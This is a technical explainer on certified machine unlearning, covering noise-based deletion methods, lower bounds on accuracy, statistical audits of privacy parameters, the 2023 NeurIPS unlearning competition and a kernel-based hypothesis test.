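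In a test on a million photographs of scenes, the model could handle more than 10,000 deletions before it had to be retrained, and each deletion took less than 1/250 as much computation as retraining. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. The certificate covered only a linear classifier. A neural network had first converted the photographs into features, and its parameters needed no unlearning because it had been trained on other, public images.

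Sekhari and colleagues use a similar Newton step and add the noise afterwards. The distance that their noise must hide scales with (k/n)², compared with k/n for plain output perturbation. Methods based on differential privacy can delete about n/√d examples before the model's expected error on new data rises noticeably, while theirs can delete at least about n/d^(1/4). With a million examples and 10,000 parameters, these limits are 10,000 and 100,000 deletions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Their algorithm also needs only some stored statistics and the examples to be deleted, so the company does not have to keep the training data.

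### Clipping and noisy fine-tuning for neural networks

The loss of a neural network has many local minima, and deleting a few examples might lead training to a different one. The convex argument therefore doesn't bound the distance between the original and retrained models. Koloskova and colleagues bound it by *clipping* the parameter vector, which means scaling it down to a fixed length C if it is longer than that. Two clipped models can be at most 2C apart, however they were trained.

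Output perturbation on a clipped model is then already certified, but it needs a lot of noise. Their *model clipping* method spreads the noise over several training steps:

1. Clip the original model to length C₀ and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₀ to every parameter.
2. Take an ordinary training step on examples from the retain set.
3. Clip the result to length C and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.
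4. Carry out steps 2 and 3 a total of T times.
5. Continue training on the retain set without clipping or noise.

The proof uses a hypothetical second run that starts from the retrained model and otherwise follows the same steps. After step 1, the centres of the two runs' distributions are at most 2C₀ apart, so the hockey-stick divergence between them is at most θ(2C₀/σ₀).

For the later steps, the proof uses a result by Balle and others on random post-processing. When two distributions go through the same random step, the divergence between them shrinks at least by a factor α. This α is the largest divergence that the step can produce between the outputs from any two starting points. The reason is that only the excess of one distribution over e^ε times the other can cause an excess after the step, and at most a fraction α of it survives. Here the step ends by clipping to length C and adding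 noise, so the centres are at most 2C apart and α is at most θ(2C/σ). After T such steps,

δ ≤ θ(2C₀/σ₀) · θ(2C/σ)^T.

δ shrinks with every step while ε stays fixed. For example, let ε = 1 and let the noise be as large as the greatest possible distance each time, so that both ratios are 1. Each θ is then 0.127, the value for the two bell curves. The first addition of noise and five further steps give 0.127⁶, or about 0.000004. Step 5 of the method uses only the retain set, so by the post-processing rule it cannot increase the divergence.

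The proof requires no assumptions about the shape of the loss or how the company trained the original model. It uses only the fact that both starting models are clipped, so the same bound would hold if the second run started from random parameters. The certificate therefore limits what the unlearned model can keep from the original model as a whole, including what came from the retain set. For example, suppose that at ε = 1, runs from the original model nearly always reach some accuracy within ten rounds of training. Runs from random parameters with the same noisy steps must then reach it at least 37% of the time, since 1/e is about 0.37.

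A second version, *gradient clipping*, clips the starting model and then the gradient in every step. The two runs start at most 2C₀ apart, and each step can add only a small distance proportional to the step size. The proof uses the Rényi divergence, another measure of how much distributions differ, whose bounds are easy to add up over many noisy steps. More steps allow less noise per step, until the extra distance they add outweighs the benefit.

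Koloskova and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used a network with 20,000 parameters, deleted a random 10% of the data, and set ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The table shows how many epochs, or passes through the training data, each method needed to reach a given accuracy.

| Accuracy | Retraining | Output perturbation, then training | Gradient clipping | Model clipping |
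|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

At 50% accuracy the savings were 23% and 20%. The unlearning competition described earlier allowed entries only about a fifth of the time that retraining takes, which would be a saving of 80%. In the plotted run, the noisy steps reduced accuracy almost to zero, and ordinary training then overtook retraining from scratch within about one epoch. The drop is not surprising given the amount of noise. One of the listed settings for model clipping is C = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, so with 20,000 parameters the noise vector has a typical length of about 71, while the clipped model has a length of at most 0.5.

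For the same setting, the list gives six noisy steps. The ratio 2C/σ is 2, so each step multiplies the divergence by at most 0.51, and six steps multiply it by at most 0.018. Noise on the starting model would have to provide the rest of the reduction to δ = 0.00001, but the list gives no value for that noise. By the formula, reaching this δ without noise on the starting model would take 18 steps.

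Another experiment used a larger network, pretrained on public photographs, and unlearned only three new layers added on top. Gradient clipping reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 about 10% faster than retraining. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it reached 60% in 32 epochs, against 34 for retraining. Differentially private training never exceeded 20% on CIFAR-100 within 50 epochs, although its task was much easier in other respects, since it had to cover the deletion of only 0.5% of the data at a total ε of 50. Group privacy makes differentially private training a poor substitute for unlearning when the forget set is large.

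### Rewind-to-delete

Rewind-to-delete, a method by Mu and Klabjan, also covers neural networks. It goes back to an earlier point in training, continues from there without the forget set, and adds noise to the final parameters. Its proof requires a *smooth* loss, which means that the gradient changes by at most β times the distance the parameters move. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* notes that the formal analysis covers only full-batch training, where every step uses the whole dataset.

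Full-batch training and smoothness both help limit the distance between a run with the forget set and a run without it. Removing k examples from a full batch of n changes the average gradient only in proportion to k/n, whereas a single deleted example can make up a large part of the gradient in a small batch. Smoothness limits how fast the runs move apart, since each step multiplies an existing distance by at most 1 plus the step size times β. If the step size times β is 0.01, a thousand steps could still enlarge an early difference about 21,000 times. Koloskova and colleagues, who propose a competing method, point out that the noise has to grow exponentially with the smoothness constant, which can make the method impractical. The published certificate also does not cover models trained on small batches, which is how neural networks are normally trained.

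### What each proof depends on

| Method | What limits the influence of the forget set | Where the noise goes |
|---|---|---|
| Private training | the privacy of each record, divided among the k deletions | into every training step |
| Output perturbation, convex loss | bounded gradients, strong convexity, training to the minimum | into the final parameters |
| Newton step | the same, and curvature that changes slowly | into the training loss or the final parameters |
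| Model clipping | clipping, and no use of the forget set in the noisy steps | into the parameters after every step |
| Rewind-to-delete | a smooth loss and full batches | into the final parameters |

None of these certificates holds without the noise, except in special cases such as least squares. A company has a reason to leave the noise out, because the model usually works better without it. The noise must also stay secret, because someone who knows the seed that generated it can subtract it from the final parameters and recover the noiseless model.

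A mathematical error can also invalidate a certificate. Besides the exact formula above, Koloskova and colleagues give a simplified formula for the noise in model clipping. In the last line of its derivation, one term has a factor of ln 1.25 (about 0.22) that does not follow from the line before, so the formula can give too little noise. For example, with one noisy step, no noise on the starting model, ε = 0.5 and a target δ of 0.00001, the exact formula gives a bound on δ of about 0.0008 for the simplified formula's noise. The error does not affect the exact formula. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* tested model clipping and rewind-to-delete experimentally, and neither result contradicted the claimed guarantee.

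### How much accuracy unlearning can save

Besides requiring computation, retraining loses whatever the model learned from the deleted data. This matters most if the deletions are one-sided. For example, an estimate of how often a coin lands heads will get worse if all the deleted tosses were heads. A certified algorithm might in principle do better than retraining, because it only has to be close to the reference and could keep some benefit from the deleted examples.

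Regehr, Kamath and Lowy worked out how large this benefit can be for smooth, strongly convex losses. They measure the *excess risk*, which is how much worse the model does on new data than the best possible model. In the worst case, and leaving out constants, the lowest excess risk that any (ε, δ)-unlearning algorithm can achieve after k deletions is

1/n + (k/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d+2)).

The first term is the ordinary error from having only n examples, and the second is the error added by unlearning. Retraining from scratch achieves 1/n + (k/n)², so an unlearning algorithm can improve on it only through the exponential factor. For a model with 1,000 parameters and ε = 1, this factor is 0.998. Halving the error added by unlearning would require an ε of about 350, which allows an observer's odds to change by a factor of e^350. For any ε that offers real protection, no algorithm can be noticeably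 more accurate than retraining unless the model has very few parameters. The remaining reasons to use certified unlearning are to save computation and storage.

The proof of this limit constructs many datasets that all leave the same retain set of zeros once their informative examples are deleted. The unlearned models must then all be close to one reference distribution. In d dimensions, a huge number of these datasets can have correct answers that are far apart. The reference distribution cannot give much probability to all of those answers, so the unlearned models can all be accurate only if e^ε is comparably large. The upper and lower limits match for estimating an average, but for other losses in this class they differ by a factor that depends on how unevenly the loss curves. The paper leaves neural networks as an open problem.

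The result separates unlearning from differential privacy in two ways, the first of which is how much error many deletions add. With δ = 0, private training has an excess risk of about 1/n + d²k²/(ε²n²). The second term is d²/ε² times the corresponding term for retraining, or a million times for 1,000 parameters and ε = 1. The gap arises because private training has to hide every possible forget set in advance, whereas an unlearning algorithm is given the examples to remove. Retraining can handle the deletion of a fixed share of the data regardless of d. The algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues can handle only n/d^(1/4) deletions, but it doesn't need access to the retain set.

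The other difference is that allowing a small δ brings no meaningful gain in accuracy for unlearning with these losses, whereas in differential privacy it often allows much more accurate results. For unlearning, the same lower limit holds for every δ up to 0.2. The Gaussian methods above need a positive δ because of the kind of noise they use, but an algorithm with δ = 0 can be just as accurate.

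Regehr and colleagues prove this with an algorithm that reaches the limit. It computes both the full-data solution and the retrained solution, so it saves no computation. With high probability it returns a random point from a small ball around the full-data solution, and otherwise one from a wide ball around the retrained solution. The reference procedure, which has nothing to delete, usually draws from a small ball around the retrained solution and otherwise from the same wide ball. The wide ball is large enough to contain the small ball around any possible full-data solution, so every output could have come from either procedure. Regehr and colleagues choose the probabilities so that the ratio of the two procedures' output densities never exceeds e^ε. When ε is much larger than d, the algorithm rarely uses the wide ball, and the "unlearned" model is almost always close to the original one.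 The algorithm satisfies the definition with δ = 0, and it beats retraining by keeping what the model had learned from the deleted examples.

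## How do trained models yield a lower bound on ε?

An auditor can train many models and count how often an attacker confuses unlearned models with retrained ones. If ε is small, every attacker makes many mistakes, so an attacker who makes few shows that ε is large. This works for both certified and heuristic algorithms, and the auditor only needs to see the models' outputs.

### The basic audit

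For the woman's photograph in the age predictor example, the auditor takes these steps:

1. Train N original models on all the photographs, each with its own seed, and run the unlearning algorithm on each of them.
2. Train N retrained models on the retain set.
3. Show all 2N models the woman's photograph and record the probability p that each gives to her true age group.
4. Turn p into its *logit*, ln(p/(1 − p)).
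5. Choose a threshold and guess "unlearned" for every model with a logit above it.
6. Count the errors. Retrained models above the threshold give the FPR, and unlearned models that are not above it give the FNR.

The logit spreads out probabilities close to 1, so that 90%, 99% and 99.9% become 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. Triantafillou and colleagues use it because it makes the distribution of scores look more like a bell curve. The logit keeps the models in the same order, so it does not change which error rates a single threshold can achieve.

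Every attacker's error rates satisfy FNR + e^ε · FPR ≥ 1 − δ, and the same inequality with the two rates swapped. Solving both for ε gives

ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR) and ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR),

and the auditor keeps the larger value. In the earlier example, 60% of unlearned models and 5% of retrained ones passed the threshold. With δ = 0, the first formula gives the 2.5 already found there. The second compares the models below the threshold and gives only ln(0.95/0.4), or about 0.9.

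### Confidence limits and the ceiling they impose

Observed error rates may differ from the true ones by chance, so auditors usually use *Clopper-Pearson intervals*, a 1934 method that turns an error count into a range for the true rate. The upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval is the rate at which that many errors or fewer would occur with a probability of 2.5%. With 1,000 models on each side, the example has 50 false positives and 400 false negatives, for which the upper limits are 6.5% and 43.1%. Putting these limits into the first formula gives ε_LB = 2.2. Each limit is too low with a probability of at most 2.5%, so the bound holds with at least 95% confidence. With only 100 models on each side and the same proportions, ε_LB would be 1.5.

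These intervals also limit the lower bound on ε that a perfect attacker can establish. If the true error rate is u, the probability of no errors among N models is (1 − u)^N. Setting this to 0.025 gives the upper limit u = 1 − 0.025^(1/N). With δ = 0, the highest possible lower bound on ε is then ln((1 − u)/u).

| Models on each side | Upper limit on each error rate | Highest possible ε_LB |
|---|---|---|
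| 5 | 52% | 0 |
| 100 | 3.6% | 3.3 |
| 500 | 0.74% | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 5.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.0037% | 10.2 |

For large N the ceiling is close to ln(N/3.7), so using ten times as many models raises it by only 2.3. Refuting a claim of ε = 10 takes about 81,000 models a side, and refuting ε = 20 takes about 1.8 billion. With 500 models a side the ceiling is 4.9, so a result of 4.9 means that the attacker made no mistakes, and the true ε could be 5 or infinite. Claims that offer real protection take far fewer models to refute. Twelve models a side are enough to reject ε = 1 if the attacker makes no mistakes.

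The auditor also has to choose the threshold using different models from those used to count the errors. Otherwise the threshold may just happen to suit those particular models. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) calls a bound from reused models "technically not valid", but notes that researchers commonly report such bounds, and also does so itself.

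### Audits of private training

The method comes from audits of differentially private training, where the auditor compares models trained with and without certain examples. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, applied it to DP-SGD, the standard private training algorithm, which clips each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise at every step. A privacy claim covers every dataset, so the auditor can test it on a deliberately unfavorable one. Jagielski and colleagues replaced up to eight training examples with copies of a single artificial example, which pointed in the direction where the training data varied least so that its effect would remain detectable after clipping. They then divided the resulting bound on ε by the number of copies, as group privacy allows.

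The audit used 500 models on each side to choose the threshold and another 500 on each side to count errors. With that many models, the largest lower bound on ε it could give at 99% confidence was 4.54. For a small neural network with a proven ε of 4, trained on shopping records, the audit gave a lower bound of 0.46, while an ordinary membership inference attack gave 0.04.

Random starting parameters greatly lowered the bound on ε. When Jagielski and colleagues trained a network on pictures of clothing without noise and from the same starting parameters each time, the attacker separated the models perfectly and the audit gave a lower bound of 4.54. With ordinary random starting parameters and the tightest clipping, the same noiseless training gave only 0.10. An unlearning audit that uses a new seed for every model has the same problem, because variation between seeds can hide the remaining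 influence of a deleted example.

A gap between 0.46 and 4 could mean that the attack is weak or that the proof is too cautious. Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, tested this with increasingly powerful attackers. They trained models on handwritten digits with a proven ε of 2. An attacker who could tamper with the gradients and see every intermediate model reached a bound that fully matched the proof, but only with a worst-case dataset, which contained either nothing or a single example. Proving a smaller ε would therefore require additional assumptions. Attackers in more realistic positions got much lower values.

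The 2023 paper by Nasr and colleagues came close to the proven values on ordinary datasets, with two training runs instead of thousands. Their attacker inserts an artificial gradient and takes a measurement at every training step, so a single run supplies many observations. They also use the fact that the noise is Gaussian. From the two error rates they calculate

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. This is the same μ as for the two bell curves earlier, so it determines ε for any chosen δ.

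The general conversion needs far more data than the Gaussian formula because it depends on rare events. For Gaussian noise with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, even the best attack gives a lower bound of only 0.3 at a false positive rate of 23%. To get close to 1, the auditor must set the threshold so high that fewer than one in 10,000 observations without the example exceed it. In a worst-case test, the general conversion needed 100 million observations to reach the proven ε, while the Gaussian formula needed about 1,000. On CIFAR-10, with a proven ε of 8 and Clopper-Pearson limits, the general conversion gave 3.6 and the Gaussian formula gave 5.8.

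*A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2022) reduces the number of models in another way, by using an interval for the ratio of the two rates. Nasr and colleagues doubt that this interval is valid when δ is above zero. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski test many examples in a single run in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*.

An unlearning auditor who sees only the finished models gets a weaker lower bound on ε. Nasr and colleagues tested this case with 1,000 models trained with a blank or mislabelled picture and 1,000 trained without it, using the logit as the score. The proven upper bound on ε was 8, and their best lower bound was about 1.6. On a dataset of random pixels and labels, they detected no leakage.

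The Gaussian formula can also exceed the ceiling in the table. In a test of training with clipping but no noise, it gave values of up to 41.0 from 1,000 models a side, with a reported maximum possible value of 44.0. Without the Gaussian assumption, 1,000 models a side cannot show more than 5.6. The excess above 5.6 depends on an assumption about the far tails, where the auditor has no observations. The training added no Gaussian noise, so nothing guaranteed that the tails were Gaussian. The same objection applies to heuristic unlearning.

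These audits can also find programming errors. Nasr and colleagues planted errors in differentially private training code with a claimed ε of 1.27. When the code clipped the average gradient instead of each example's gradient, their audit found an ε above 35. When the code added too little noise, the audit detected the violation at a true ε of 1.57, while the general conversion missed it even at 2.17. An audit can similarly test the code of a certified unlearning algorithm, which the algorithm's proof does not cover.

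### The 2023 NeurIPS competition

The first large application to unlearning was the competition with the age predictor. The competition was held because researchers measured unlearning in different ways and could not compare their methods directly, according to Google Research's *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge*. It ran on Kaggle from 11 September to 30 November 2023 and, according to Triantafillou and colleagues, received 1,923 submissions from 1,121 teams.

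The original model was a ResNet-18 trained to sort photographs of faces into ten age groups. It correctly classified 99.0% of its training photographs and 96.4% of new ones. The forget set made up about 2% of the training data and included every training photograph of each person in it. Nearly all of these photographs belonged to the most common age group. Teams submitted code without seeing the photographs, the models or the attacks. The organisers ran each algorithm 512 times, with a total limit of eight hours, or about 56 seconds per run. They compared the results with 512 retrained models, and used a fresh split of the data for the final ranking.

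For each photograph in the forget set, the organisers computed the logit of every model's confidence in the right age group and tried two kinds of decision rule:

- A single threshold assigns scores above it to the group of models with the higher median.
- A double threshold assigns scores between two values to the group with the more sharply peaked distribution. This helps when unlearned models cluster around one score and retrained models spread out on both sides of it.

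They put each rule's observed error rates and a small fixed δ into the two formulas and kept the largest ε. If a rule made no errors, they set ε to infinity. If it made errors of only one kind, they discarded it, assuming that the zero came from having too few models. The largest possible finite ε therefore comes from a rule with one error of each kind, which with 512 models on each side is ln 511, or about 6.2.

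The *forgetting score* is the average number of points per photograph in the forget set. A photograph's points halve with each 0.5 increase in its ε, so one with an ε of 3 gets 1/64 as many points as one with an ε below 0.5. The final score multiplies this average by two ratios of the unlearned models' accuracy to the retrained models' accuracy, one on the retain set and one on new photographs. These ratios lower the score of an algorithm that forgets well but damages the model.

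### Cheaper variants and the leading entries

After the competition, the organisers retested seven of the top eight entries with 1,024 models on each side of the comparison. In the most thorough version, they repeated the whole experiment 20 times with new models. They compared this with three versions that used less computation.

| Version | Original models | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| New models for each repetition | 20,480 | 20,480 |
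| Random draws from a shared pool | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| The same models for every repetition | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| A single original model | 1 | 1,024 |

The first three versions gave similar forgetting scores and a stable ranking. The fourth, which the competition had used, underestimated team Fanchuan's entry. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that Fanchuan's algorithm adds no noise of its own. An algorithm without randomness would turn a single original model into the same unlearned model every time. An attacker could easily tell 512 copies of that model from 512 different retrained models, even if the algorithm would match retraining perfectly when started from many different original models. The competition's version therefore measured a different distribution from the one in the formal definition.

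Most entries first damaged the original model and then repaired it by training on the retain set. The entry called Sebastian reset the 99% of weights with the smallest values. Seif added Gaussian noise to some layers. Fanchuan first pushed the predictions for the forget set towards equal probabilities for all age groups. Several entries beat the five published methods in the comparison on both the forgetting score and the final score. Sebastian had the best forgetting score but was also penalised the most for reduced accuracy. The organisers tuned the published methods on the same score to make the comparison fairer, but the teams had designed their algorithms to do well on it from the start.

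Simply training further on the retain set gave the lowest forgetting score. The resulting models were right on 93.6% of the forget set, compared with 85.6% for retrained models. This accuracy gap is a popular measure of unlearning, but it was a poor substitute for the forgetting score because methods with similar gaps had very different scores.

Not all the leading entries transferred to a second task, recognising handwritten characters. Sebastian was by far the best method there with its settings unchanged, while a small search found no good settings for Fanchuan. In the original task, some photographs had an ε close to the maximum under all twelve methods, but the hardest photographs were largely different for the two entries with the best forgetting scores.

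### A score for ranking

The competition's ε is an estimate, not a valid lower bound, because it has no confidence limits and is the largest of many results from the same models. Suppose an algorithm retrains, so that its true ε is zero, and an auditor sorts the 1,024 scores from highest to lowest. Each of the top four scores is equally likely to come from an unlearned or a retrained model, so the probability that at most one comes from a retrained model is 5/16. When that happens, some threshold has at least three unlearned models and only one retrained model above it, which gives an estimate of at least ln 3, or 1.1, if δ is negligible. The same can happen at the bottom of the list. An auditor who tries every threshold will get an ε of 1.1 or more for over half of the photographs, despite perfect unlearning. Clopper-Pearson limits for a count of three against one would give a bound of zero.

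This bias affects all entries, so it matters less for a ranking. Triantafillou and colleagues tested its size by choosing the thresholds on one set of models and counting the errors on another, with smoothing to avoid error rates of zero. The forgetting scores improved slightly, but the ranking stayed the same, as it did when they varied the number of models used for counting. This is good evidence that the score ranks algorithms reliably on this task, but it does not make any single ε a bound.

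An auditor could get a valid bound from the same models, for example by using half of them to choose a rule for each photograph and the other half to count errors, with stricter confidence limits to account for the number of photographs. With 512 models a side and 500 photographs, the highest possible bound at 95% confidence would be about 3.2, which is still enough to refute a claim of ε = 1 or 2.

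The forgetting score is an average over photographs, which is another reason not to treat it as a measure of ε. An algorithm that forgets 90% of the photographs almost perfectly and leaves the other 10% fully recognisable gets 90% of the available points, while one with an ε of 0.7 for every photograph gets only half. The first algorithm is much worse by the formal definition, which has to hold for every photograph. The organisers considered using the largest ε in the forget set, but worried that it would be too pessimistic and found that it hardly distinguished between algorithms. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* groups the forgetting score with measures of how completely each example has been unlearned, rather than with lower bounds on an algorithm's ε.

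The evaluation also takes far more compute than the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid. A company with one set of deletion requests would have to train hundreds of models to check the result, when retraining a single model would solve the problem. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that a company could test an algorithm once and then use it for many requests, but only with strong evidence that it performs equally well on new forget sets and datasets.

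Later work has used the metric to compare methods. In *When unlearning is free*, Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025) asked whether a developer can leave examples that hardly influenced the model out of the forget set. They combined this idea with leading competition entries and evaluated the results using the competition's metric, running time, accuracy and a membership inference attack. The results were comparable to unlearning the full forget set, and running time fell by up to about 50% when they also removed such examples from the retain set. An average over examples is weak evidence here because it would barely change if the model had memorised a few of the examples left out.

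Georgiev, Park and colleagues also compared the outputs of unlearned and retrained models, but they measured the difference with a Kullback-Leibler divergence instead of ε. Their measure, KLoM, compares the models' margins, which are scores of how strongly a model favors the right answer. KLoM avoids the search for a best threshold, but it does not produce an ε that an auditor can compare with a certificate.

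## How does the kernel hockey-stick test work?

In the previous section's audits, the auditor reduces each model to one number and looks for a threshold that separates unlearned models from retrained ones. With several numbers per model, such as the scores for all ten age groups, there are endless ways to separate the two, and most of them miss the difference. If P is the distribution of outputs from unlearned models and Q the distribution from retrained ones, the best choice is the witness function of the hockey-stick divergence, which picks out the outputs where the ratio dP/dQ exceeds e^ε. Ribero and colleagues, in a paper for the AISTATS conference in May 2026, estimate this ratio from samples and build a hypothesis test on it.

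### Estimating the density ratio

The test uses a *Gaussian kernel*, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/b²), to measure how similar two outputs are. The kernel is 1 for identical outputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The *bandwidth* b sets how quickly it falls, with the kernel at 0.37 when the outputs are b apart and 0.02 when they are 2b apart.

Let m_P(u) be the average similarity of a point u to the samples from P, and m_Q(u) its average similarity to the samples from Q. If m_P(u) is much larger than m_Q(u), outputs near u are probably more common under P. A formula by Chen and colleagues turns this difference into an estimate r of the ratio dP/dQ:

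r = 1 + (C_Q + λI)^(−1) (m_P − m_Q).

C_Q is an operator that averages a function over the samples from Q, giving more weight to those near u. Applying its inverse amounts to dividing by the density of Q. I is the identity, and λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the *regularisation*, a deliberate bias that keeps the estimate stable. (This is the form in the proofs of Ribero and colleagues. Their matrix version has the two samples interchanged, so anyone who copies it literally will estimate dQ/dP.)

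The formula is easiest to understand when outputs fall into separate categories and the kernel is 1 within a category and 0 otherwise. It then becomes

r(u) = (p(u) + λ) / (q(u) + λ),

where p(u) and q(u) are the shares of the two samples in category u. If 30% of unlearned and 10% of retrained models give some answer, the raw ratio is 3. The estimate is 2.8 with λ = 0.01, 2.0 with λ = 0.1 and 1.2 with λ = 1. Regularisation pulls every ratio towards 1, which matters most for rare outputs. An answer that one of 250 unlearned models gives and no retrained model gives has an infinite raw ratio, but with λ = 0.01 the estimate is only 1.4. The Gaussian kernel extends the same idea to continuous outputs, where no two samples are exactly alike, by letting nearby samples count as partly the same.

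### Counting the marked outputs

The test marks every output where r is at least e^ε. It estimates the hockey-stick divergence as the share of P samples marked, minus e^ε times the share of Q samples marked.

Suppose an auditor has 500 unlearned and 500 retrained models and wants to test ε = 1. Half of each group serve to estimate r. Among the other half, the test marks 90 of 250 unlearned models (36%) and 20 of 250 retrained ones (8%). The estimate is

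0.36 − 2.718 × 0.08 = 0.14.

The test then swaps P and Q, which gives a different set of marked outputs. If that set contains 16% of the retrained models and 8% of the unlearned ones, the estimate is 0.16 − 2.718 × 0.08 = −0.06. An estimate can be negative even though the true divergence never is, because the test may mark the wrong outputs or the counts may be off by chance. The test keeps the larger of the two values, 0.14.

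The test estimates r on one set of models and counts marked outputs on another. This avoids the bias in the competition's ε, which came from choosing and scoring a rule on the same models. For any fixed set of marked outputs, the estimate is on average no larger than the true divergence, because the true divergence is the maximum over all sets.

Ribero and colleagues also tried two more direct approaches. The first put the estimated ratio into the definition of a divergence, written as an average over Q alone, and detected far fewer differences. The second searched for the best smooth witness function and did badly because the true witness jumps from 0 to 1. For two bell curves three units apart, the smooth function blurred the jump, while marking outputs by their estimated ratio reproduced it well.

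### A threshold from shuffled data

An estimate of 0.14 might still arise by chance. To check, the auditor pools all 1,000 models, shuffles the labels "unlearned" and "retrained", and repeats the whole calculation, including the estimation of r. If 12 of 999 shuffles give at least 0.14, the p-value is (1 + 12)/(1 + 999) = 0.013, which is below 0.05, so the test rejects.

This *permutation test* is valid because, if P and Q are the same distribution, the labels carry no information and the real labelling is equivalent to another random shuffle. Its estimate then has at most a 5% chance of ranking among the highest 5%. This is true for any number of samples and any statistic, however poor the estimate of r.

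The same reasoning lets the test try many settings at once. A small bandwidth suits narrow differences and a large one broad differences, and the best λ also depends on the kind of difference. Ribero and colleagues therefore use five bandwidths, based on the distances between the samples, and six values of λ from 0.0001 to 10. They combine the 30 estimates T₁ to T₃₀ into a soft maximum,

(1/κ) · ln(the average of e^(κT) over the 30 settings),

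with κ = √(n(n − 1)) for n samples a side. For 500 samples, the result is within 0.007 of the largest of the 30 estimates. Searching for the best setting does not cause extra false alarms when P = Q, because every shuffle gets the same search.

Some settings contribute nothing at some values of ε. With λ = 10, the estimated ratio cannot exceed about 1.14, so at ε = 1 this setting marks nothing and returns zero.

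### Convergence and cost

Ribero and colleagues prove that the estimated divergence approaches the true one as the samples grow. With N samples a side for estimating the ratio and M for counting, the error is, with high probability, at most a constant times

N^(−(θ−1)/(2(θ+1))) + M^(−1/2).

The number θ, which is above 1 and at most 2, describes how smooth the difference between P and Q is, as measured by the kernel. Formally, m_P − m_Q, computed from the true distributions, must equal C_Q applied θ times to some function, where θ may be a fraction. The second term is the usual sampling error, and halving it takes four times as many samples. The first term shrinks much more slowly. At θ = 2 it is N^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many samples, and going from 500 to 5,000 samples reduces it by only about a third. At θ = 1.5, halving it takes 1,024 times as many.

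The smoothness assumption excludes some important cases because, with a bounded kernel, it requires the true ratio dP/dQ to be bounded. For the normal distributions N(1,1) and N(0,1), the ratio is e^(x − 1/2), which grows without limit. The rate therefore does not apply to them, even though certified unlearning mostly relies on Gaussian noise. It also does not apply to a model that leaks a secret that no retrained model emits, because that ratio is infinite. For the hockey-stick divergence, the theorem also assumes that the estimated ratio has a bounded density near e^ε, which fails for procedures with only a few possible outputs. The test can still work in these cases, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

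The same rate guarantees that the test detects a difference with a chosen probability (its power) if the divergence exceeds the error above multiplied by a constant and a factor that depends on the two error rates. The constant depends on the unknown distributions, so an auditor can't use the theorem to calculate how many models to train. Ribero and colleagues also state that the probability of rejection tends to 1 for any fixed P ≠ Q. This claim needs a correction for the hockey-stick test, because the proof requires a positive divergence, and when ε > 0 two different distributions can have a divergence of exactly zero.

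The test is also limited by computing time. Estimating r involves inverting a matrix with one row per sample, which takes time proportional to the cube of the sample size, so ten times as many samples take about a thousand times as long. The test repeats the calculation for every setting and every shuffle, so 30 settings and 999 shuffles require about 30,000 estimates of r in each direction. Half a million samples would be infeasible. This limit is often acceptable for unlearning, because each sample can be a separately trained model, as in the same paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, and training thousands of models usually takes more computation than the test.

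### False alarms when ε is above zero

The permutation argument assumes that P = Q. At ε = 0, this assumption covers the whole null hypothesis, because the divergence is then the total variation distance, which is zero only for identical distributions. At any larger ε, the null hypothesis also includes pairs of distributions that differ but stay within the limit. Neither the theorem that Ribero and colleagues cite nor the 5% guarantee covers these pairs.

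The survey on drug use, with its "yes" rates of 75% for users and 25% for non-users, shows why. A claim of e^ε = 3 is true there, so a test should accept it. Take 500 answers from each group, the simple kernel for categories and a tiny λ:

1. The estimated ratio for "yes" comes out above 3 in about half of all experiments, by chance, and the test then marks "yes".
2. On the fresh half of the answers, the share of "yes" among users minus three times the share among non-users has a true value of zero, so it comes out positive about half of the time.
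3. In the shuffled data, both groups answer "yes" about 50% of the time. The estimated ratio stays close to 1, the test marks nothing, and every shuffle gives exactly zero.

Any positive estimate therefore exceeds the estimate from every shuffle, and the test rejects a true claim in about a quarter of experiments. Also checking the other direction, where the answer "no" has the same ratio of 3, raises the share to more than a third. Collecting more answers does not lower it, because the chances in the first two steps stay near one half at any sample size.

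In general, this happens because shuffling simulates the case where P and Q are equal, while the claim allows them to differ by a factor of e^ε. Ribero and colleagues prove that the estimated ratio tends to 1 under shuffling, so for ε above 0 the threshold falls towards zero. This does no harm for pairs well inside the limit. If the two groups answered "yes" 60% and 40% of the time, the test would almost never estimate a ratio above 3, so it would mark nothing. The danger is greatest for procedures that reach the e^ε limit, such as the survey. Correctly calibrated Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of its centre, is another example because its ratio is exactly e^ε over a wide range of outputs.

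In the Google Research blog post *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, Ribero (2026) promises that the test controls false positives for any sample size. That is correct for ε = 0. For a positive ε, a rejection shows that P and Q differ, but a p-value below 0.05 does not by itself give 95% confidence that they differ by more than the claim allows. Even a sound rejection would refute only a claim with δ = 0.

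### The classifier in DP-Auditorium

The older tester in DP-Auditorium, the software library by Kong and colleagues, does not have this problem. It trains a classifier, usually a small neural network, to tell samples from P and Q apart. The training data are deliberately unbalanced: each sample comes from Q with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and from P otherwise. If A is the accuracy of the best possible classifier on such data, then

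HS = (1 + e^ε) · A − e^ε.

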